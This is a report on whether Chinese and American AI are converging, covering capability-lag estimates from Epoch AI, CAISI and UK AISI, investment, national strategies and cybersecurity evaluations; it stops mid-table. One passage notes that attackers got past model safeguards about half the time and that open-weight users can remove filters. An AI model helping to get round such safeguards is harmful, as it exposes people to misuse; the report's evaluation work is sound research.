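# China and the United States in AI: Are Capabilities and Safety Practice Converging or Diverging?

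## What would count as convergence?

Companies in the United States and China make most of the world's strongest AI models, the systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The *AI Index 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a yearly survey, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the two countries' AI sectors are growing more alike. The answer matters for trade policy, for judging how long an American lead might last, and for whether the two governments could agree on rules for dangerous systems.

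Part of the disagreement is about what "convergence" means. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) described the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". The same month, Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's top models trail American ones by several months or more. Both statements can be true, because Stanford compared scores while Chan compared dates, and a small difference in score may take months to make up.

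### Models, compute and benchmarks

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a program responds to an input. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

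Both stages use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a reference chip such as Nvidia's H100. A developer that is short of compute may have to train a smaller model or serve fewer customers. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, add another possible cost: several people they spoke to argued that scarce chips leave Chinese developers with less for safety testing. (That argument also suits companies that want the chips.)

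A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached so far. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because others have passed it.

Developers release their models in two main ways. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, usually an app or a paid API. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, modify and run the model. Many people use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, but "open-source" implies a fuller release, and developers of open-weight models often keep the training data private.

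Whether a developer releases a model's weights affects its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Developers can train a model to refuse, put filters around it, and watch for misuse after release. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes how developers combine these layers so that one failure does less damage. But in tests, sophisticated attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out the filters and monitoring, so protection depends more on what the developer trained into the model.

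Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Once all the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, testers can no longer use it to distinguish them. Some rankings rely on people's preferences instead. On the Arena leaderboard, which Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) uses, people vote for the model's answer they prefer, and a formula modelled on chess ratings turns the votes into scores.

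### Size, direction and cause

People who say that two countries are converging may mean that they are already close, that they are getting closer, or that one is imitating the other. These are claims about the size of the gap, how it is changing, and why, so each needs different evidence.

Finding the size of the difference between the two countries requires one measurement in each, on the same scale and at about the same date. A small difference does not by itself show convergence, since the two countries may have been closer a year earlier.

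Judging whether China and the United States are converging requires comparing them on at least two dates. A definition from political science carries over well to AI. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define policy convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time. They measure it as a fall in the standard deviation, a statistic for how spread out a set of numbers is, between one date and a later one. If one country scores *a* and the other *b*, the standard deviation is |*a* − *b*| / 2, so convergence means that the distance between *a* and *b* has shrunk. Both countries can improve quickly, raising the average, (*a* + *b*) / 2, without coming any closer. Holzinger and Knill class this as common movement without convergence.

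Stanford's figures show the two countries converging in measured performance but diverging in private investment, so convergence has to be judged separately for each feature. On two widely used benchmarks, MMLU (exam-style questions from many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems), the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024. By March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI in 2024, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. In 2025 investment rose to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of more than 23 to 1.

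The 2.7% gap is a difference in score and doesn't show how long a Chinese developer would need to close it. The investment totals leave out the Chinese government's guidance funds, which invest state money in companies, and Stanford HAI warns that private figures alone probably understate China's spending.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Holzinger and Knill list five ways in which policies become alike: one government forces a policy on another, governments comply with the same international law, they adjust their rules to keep their industries competitive, they learn from or imitate each other, or they respond separately to the same problem. Force is an unlikely explanation between two powers of this size. For American and Chinese AI, the explanations worth testing are copying, shared pressures and independent discovery.

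Copying happens in policy as well as in engineering. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observes that China's AI policy community readily adapts good ideas from the United States, and argues that Americans should be as willing to learn in return. Shared pressures can also produce convergence without copying. *Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, argues that cities and regions in both countries face similar problems and arrive at similar answers, even while their national governments compete. Independent discovery applies more to laboratories, where two teams may each find the same training method because it works, without knowing about each other.

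Holzinger and Knill repeat a warning from the political scientist Colin Bennett that similar policies in two countries don't prove that either country influenced the other. Copying does not guarantee similarity either. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies spread, treats diffusion as a process that may or may not make countries more alike. A regulator could borrow one idea from another country while the rest of its rules become less like that country's.

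The cause of any convergence affects whether it would last. If Chinese models stay close to American ones mainly because their developers train them on American models' outputs, American companies could widen the gap by cutting off access. That would have much less effect if both sides mostly work from the same published research.

Safety practice is harder to compare than scores or dollars because the same words can mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities (2026)*, a study of how governments talk about AI, finds that the US, the EU and China share a vocabulary of safety, risk and accountability, but their regulatory frameworks remain fundamentally different. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from deliberate harm), and people close to China's regulators told Graylin that in practice they take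 it to mean security and control of information. Testing methods may be changing differently from law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, now evaluates dangerous capabilities in ways closer to American and British practice, though regulation has not followed. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) cite earlier policy research in which the trend also varied by issue.

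### Two national strategies

The investment gap results partly from strategy. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) describes the United States as betting on having the most capable models and China as betting on putting good-enough models to use everywhere.

Most US investment in AI is private. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts US public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, less than a tenth of what private investors spent in 2025 alone. The federal government mostly tries to remove obstacles for companies. According to Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026), it relies on voluntary cooperation with frontier developers and avoids the mandatory filing and pre-release approval that China uses. Although the United States leads in models, Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in the world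 for adoption of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population.

China set out its "AI Plus" approach in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council, the country's central government, wants AI used in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for the uptake of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It promises government funding and procurement, long-term capital, shared computing power and support for open-source projects. Ministries and agencies then write plans for particular sectors. A manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in factories.

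The contrast is one of emphasis. The same State Council text also supports new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, which a country interested only in adoption would not need. Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, but notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to build it.

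### The main developers and institutions

| Name | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | US | Makes the Claude models |
| Google DeepMind | US | Google's AI laboratory; makes the Gemini models |
| Meta | US | Owner of Facebook; known for its open-weight Llama models |
| xAI | US | Elon Musk's AI company; makes the Grok models |
| DeepSeek | China | Makes low-cost open-weight models |
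| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud company; makes the Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | China | Start-up; makes the Kimi models |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Company spun out of Tsinghua University; makes the GLM models |
| ByteDance | China | Owner of TikTok; makes chatbots and the Seedance video generator |
| Tencent | China | Owner of WeChat; makes its own models and sells cloud computing |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US | Tests AI models for the federal government, within the standards agency NIST |
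| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China | Regulates the internet, including public AI services |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | China | State-affiliated institute; tests models, works on standards and advises on policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Builds open-weight models and develops methods for testing others |
| Concordia AI | China | Beijing-based organisation that studies and promotes AI safety |

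The two lists of companies differ more than they appear to in the table. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models, including some unlikely ones. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026. The number of Chinese competitors may shrink, however. Graylin saw far fewer models on show in Shanghai in July 2026 than the year before, when there were a hundred or more, and judged that consolidation was well advanced.

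The two countries' testing bodies do not correspond exactly either. Triolo, who also attended the Shanghai conference, describes a network of Chinese laboratories, institutes and standards bodies rather than a single counterpart to CAISI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of the technical skill, but Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal authority to require other companies to submit their models before release.

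### Disagreement inside each country

"China" and "the US" are shorthand for many organisations, which may take different positions on issues such as openness. The State Council promotes open-source AI, and the heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they were under no government pressure to stop publishing model weights. But Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests three possible explanations: the companies have not heard yet, officials disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction is narrower than it sounds. Alibaba already keeps some of its models more closed, which other Chinese developers attribute to business reasons.

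Attitudes to safety also vary within China. Graylin found that most leading developers treat safety as compliance with government rules, while the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic and even existential risks.

Americans disagree about export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Supporters say the controls give the United States time, and point to Chinese chips that remain about two generations behind. Critics say the controls push Chinese companies into workarounds that will outlast the policy. Chan wants to keep controls on the most advanced chips, but expects them to slow China only in the near term and to speed up its chip industry later. Americans also disagree about AI regulation. The White House favours voluntary cooperation and wants to limit what states can do, but Caixin Global notes that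 California and New York have passed laws with binding safety requirements for frontier developers.

Neither government has a single office that could settle such matters. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on the planned talks between the two governments, describes technical testing, national-security authority and industrial policy as scattered across separate agencies in both countries.

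## How far behind are the best Chinese models, and is the gap closing?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and ten months behind the best American ones. The range is wide because testers choose different tasks and use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The gap on public rankings shrank for much of the year and looked small by the end of the summer, but it was larger on tests whose questions developers had not seen. One popular ranking showed a much bigger American lead in November, but only after its method changed.

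Researchers often express the gap as a capability lag, meaning how long ago the leading country's models first matched the other country's current best. If a Chinese model released in June performs as well as an American model from the previous December, the lag is six months.

### Months and points on Epoch AI's index

One of the longest records comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because a test hard enough for 2026 models would have been far too hard for 2023 models. On the ECI, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

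On this index, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, when the data end. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model released by then and finding the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. It then averages the lag across every day in the record. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

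A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops. An average over all days therefore tends to be longer than a lag measured on the day such a model comes out. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. None had passed OpenAI's o3, which scores nearly 147 and came out in April of that year, so by mid-December the lag was about eight months.

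Epoch AI later found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, and 8 ECI points behind. This is roughly a comparison between China and the United States, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed.

It is tempting to conclude that the lag fell from seven months to four, but the two figures come from different comparisons with different rules. Epoch's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Compared with that figure, the gap grew slightly in early 2026. (The earlier period includes years when Meta's Llama models, which are American, were among the strongest open-weight models, so that figure isn't purely about China either.)

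The four-month estimate also depends on a generous definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

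Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, shows how much this matters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so on the stricter rule K2.6 was five months behind at release. But the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily, so on the generous rule K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and perhaps with later models, which would shorten its lag.

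Months and points are different quantities. A gap in points is the distance between two models on the same day, while a lag in months is the time the leaders took to cover that distance. The link between them is the speed of the frontier:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points gained per month

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate from Epoch's strict rule than to the four-month estimate from its generous one.

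If frontier progress speeds up, a country can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in points. Epoch puts progress among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points, while at 14 points a year it is a gap of about 8. Conversely, if American progress slowed, the gap in points could shrink while the lag in months stayed the same or even grew.

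The gap in points hardly changed between December 2025 and April 2026. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, a difference of 7.7. By late April, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a difference of 7.8. Both sides gained about five points, which in Holzinger and Knill's terms is common movement without convergence.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

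CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. It found that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning their questions are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, a benchmark built by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

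| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
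| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | All domains | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

Most of the gap comes from the first three rows. On the other six benchmarks, V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and on four of them it matches or beats the older Claude Opus 4.6. The gap also depends on CAISI's weighting, which counts each of the five domains equally, so the three mathematics benchmarks, where V4 does best, together count only as much as ARC-AGI-2 alone.

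To combine the results, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. If students answer different sets of questions, counting correct answers is unfair because some students get harder questions. IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, by looking for the values that best explain who answered what correctly. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The analysis covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones, which let CAISI place V4 on the same scale as models from previous years.

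In the simplest version of IRT, which CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. If its ability is higher, the probability rises towards 1, and if its ability is lower, it falls towards 0.

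The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities.

The combined scores in the table are these abilities on a more convenient scale. In a later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds. (The V4 evaluation gives the same scale in rounded form, as a threefold increase for every 200 points.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is therefore

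10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, and it should solve the task 14 times out of 15, or about 93% of the time. If V4 solves a task only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 99% of the time, which leaves almost no visible gap. This is one reason the two models look so similar on the mathematics benchmarks.

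A fourteenfold difference in odds also looks smaller in a benchmark's overall score, because benchmarks mix tasks of medium difficulty, where the gap is large, with easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that both usually fail. For example, if a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks that V4 solves 95%, 50% and 2% of the time, V4 would score 49% overall and GPT-5.5 would score 72%.

Each model's estimate has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the difference is 460 points, give or take about 40, and the odds ratio is roughly between 11 and 18. The margin doesn't account for error from using a single ability score for each model across all kinds of task. A single score fits V4 poorly, since it almost matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind on abstract puzzles. The 93% is therefore best read as an average across domains.

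### Public and private tests

DeepSeek reported benchmark results that put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But CAISI scored Opus 4.6 about 200 points above V4, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

Some developers on the forum Hacker News disputed the government's assessment, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), an article on a small technology site. They objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks and pointed to a popular thread that called the DeepSeek evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a "hit piece". Others posted results in which V4 performed at the frontier on advanced academic problems for a fraction of the cost.

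The critics reasonably object that outsiders cannot check a private test, and that this one came from a government with a stake in the answer. CAISI had been open about its wider interest. When it announced its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it put "shortcomings and risks" in the headline and warned in the summary of risks to US national security.

CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. Committing in advance is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmarks were the right ones. A tester can favour one side without meaning to, for example by including more of the tasks that its own country's companies care about.

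Better support for CAISI comes from people outside the US government who found the same pattern. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared Chinese and American models before June 2026 and found the Chinese models lagging by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own four-month estimate may be too low.

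The usual explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, known as "benchmaxxing". A company can do this without cheating, by seeing which benchmarks it is losing on and buying training data that resembles them. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, describes this as normal across a remarkable number of laboratories. It suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price and ability to raise money. Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be tuning to the tests without realising it.

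Even careful testers can change a model's scores by several points through their choice of prompt. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems. Without that prompt, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on those benchmarks, so a tester who omitted the prompt would have reported an American lead in mathematics that was mostly due to formatting.

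Any comparison of released models may understate the American lead, because American companies do not always release their most capable models and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results. Chinese companies may also hold back their best models, but a company that publishes its weights to attract users has less reason to do so.

The private tests deserve more weight as a measure of general ability, since people usually use benchmarks to predict how a model will handle work it hasn't seen. But the public results may better reflect how a model will perform for a company that needs it for a common, well-understood task.

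### Why Stanford's gap looks so small

Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure for the American lead in March 2026 comes from votes on the Arena leaderboard. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the percentage makes the gap seem smaller than it is.

The trouble is that a chess-type rating has no true zero. Zero kilograms means no weight at all, so it makes sense to call one object 10% heavier than another. A rating of zero does not mean a complete absence of ability. Only the difference between two ratings matters, because the formula for the expected win rate uses nothing else:

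win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference in points. Suppose the top American model had a rating of 1,500. A 2.7% lead would then be about 40 points, and the formula gives a win rate of about 56%. People would prefer the American model in 56 comparisons out of 100 and the Chinese model in 44.

Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the difference at 40 points and the win rate at 56%, but the percentage lead would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points from the original ratings would raise it to 8%. The percentage therefore depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Because ratings start high, even large gaps become small percentages. At 1,500, a 200-point lead would be only 13%, although the stronger model would win 76% of comparisons.

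A 56% win rate is fairly close to even, so Stanford was right that the two models were near each other on Arena. But people's preferences in short exchanges are not the same as a model's capabilities. Many users ask questions that all the leading models can answer, and they may vote on tone or layout. They may also be unable to tell which of two long technical answers is correct. CAISI's tasks have answers that a program can check, and many are hard enough to separate the strongest models from the rest.

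A model can be the most popular without being the most capable, which also helps explain why two findings seem to conflict. Epoch AI found no Chinese model at the frontier at any time from 2023 to 2025. Stanford's index, as reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), had American and Chinese models trading places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025.

### Narrowing through the summer

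The best evidence on whether the gap is closing comes from testers who repeated the same comparison over time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that China's leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By mid-2026, it put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two ranges overlap, but both the low and high estimates fell.

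A trend is harder to see in CAISI's evaluations. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was still behind the leading American models. V4 was eight months behind in April 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, was six months behind, performing about as well as GPT-5.2 from December.

This apparent gain of two months is uncertain because CAISI had changed the tests. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2 left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest domains, and added a cybersecurity benchmark. On PortBench, the held-out software test that CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 scored 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 also scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had described it as roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

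Public rankings showed faster progress. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 fourth on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher and that GLM-5.2 came out about four months after the comparable American model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, followed in July. Within hours of its launch, it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, NDTV reported. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models it had tested. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, called K3's benchmark scores exceptionally strong but found the model brittle in ways that made him suspect tuning to the tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but his suspicion fits the pattern that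 Ihle found in earlier Chinese models.

By August, two Chinese models were three points behind Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis's index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of 60 for Kimi K3 and Z.ai's new GLM-5.3, 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 had about two months earlier.

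Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, reported the steepest fall in the gap. Its measure averaged 10–15% over the 12 months before June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. It was 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

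These percentages are mainly useful for showing whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6%, while Artificial Analysis's scores put it at about 17%, so its size depends on the scale used. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same Bloomberg research, notes that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of work in a computer terminal, but 13 against 26 on long programming tasks.

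Chinese experts also disagreed about how close the two countries were. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. That is shorter than almost any measured lag. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker than American ones in demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu's description more closely matches CAISI's table, where V4 keeps up on exam-style questions but falls behind on puzzles and long programming tasks.

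### A wider gap in the autumn?

In September, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated a gap of about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, the same outlet's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. It cited tighter limits on renting advanced chips and new defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

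Its main evidence was Artificial Analysis's index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap between the two countries' leading models had grown from 3 points in August to 18.

Those two numbers are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between. Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, and its successor scored 47 in November. Moonshot is unlikely to have released a flagship so much worse than its last one; it is more likely that the index became harder. Chinese models also had more trouble with particular parts of the new version, such as a test of how often a model makes things up. Part of the wider gap may therefore be an old weakness that the previous version did not measure.

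Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind applies only to cybersecurity, although Tom's Hardware cited it as a gap in intelligence generally between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) also describe the result as a cybersecurity gap in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimate doesn't show that the overall gap has grown from Epoch's earlier figure of four months.

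The best American models had kept improving. By 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 on Epoch's main index, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored about 159 in April. A rise of roughly 7 points in six months is close to Epoch's long-run rate of 14 a year, allowing for small revisions between editions of the index. So if the gap did widen by October, slower Chinese progress is a more likely reason than faster American progress. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai had delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips, which would be consistent with that.

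Measuring the gap in time rather than points avoids part of the problem with Artificial Analysis's new scale. If a tester makes an index harder and rescores all the old models, their scores change, but the date on which an American model first reached a given level may not. That date will change if the new tests alter the order of the models, which could happen if Chinese models are especially weak on them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model he highlighted, 177 days behind.

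Raschka's three-month lag and the nine months suggested in Tom's Hardware were published within about two weeks of each other. Raschka measured the lag, while the nine-month figure is partly a forecast of what the new restrictions will do. The case for a large slowdown by early December is therefore weak, although a lag based on public scores probably makes Chinese models look better than they are, as it did earlier in the year. A delay at Z.ai or Moonshot would also take time to show up in such figures, because the lag grows only as months pass without a stronger Chinese release.

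## Is the gap the same in every kind of work?

Chinese models nearly match American ones in mathematics and exam-style science but are further behind on long programming tasks and the hardest cybersecurity work. China is level or ahead in other areas. Its models often do the same job for much less money, and its factories install more industrial robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

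Some of the weak areas are long-standing. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI found the largest gap in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved 20–80% more tasks, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. The American lead in mathematics was slight. DeepSeek V4 Pro had much the same strengths and weaknesses the following spring.

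Other Chinese developers' models have different strengths. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity, where V4 Pro had performed poorly.

### Cybersecurity

The most detailed comparisons are in cybersecurity, partly because defenders want to know how soon attackers could have the abilities of today's best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked these abilities since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the Chinese lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but this estimate applies only to cybersecurity.

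UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest call for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

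The lag was longer on UK AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was more than seven months.

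Clark connects the longer lag to the common industry view that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. UK AISI is more cautious. It has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and it can't tell whether models stall because they lack a security skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. The second explanation would fit the trouble Chinese models have with long programming tasks.

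A lag of a few months is a large difference in cybersecurity because the best models are improving quickly. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). On that trend, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Two American models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend, so the same lag may now mean a larger difference in ability.

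The effect of those jumps showed in July, when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the most cyber-capable American models. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark that gives a model 41 known software flaws and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
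| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
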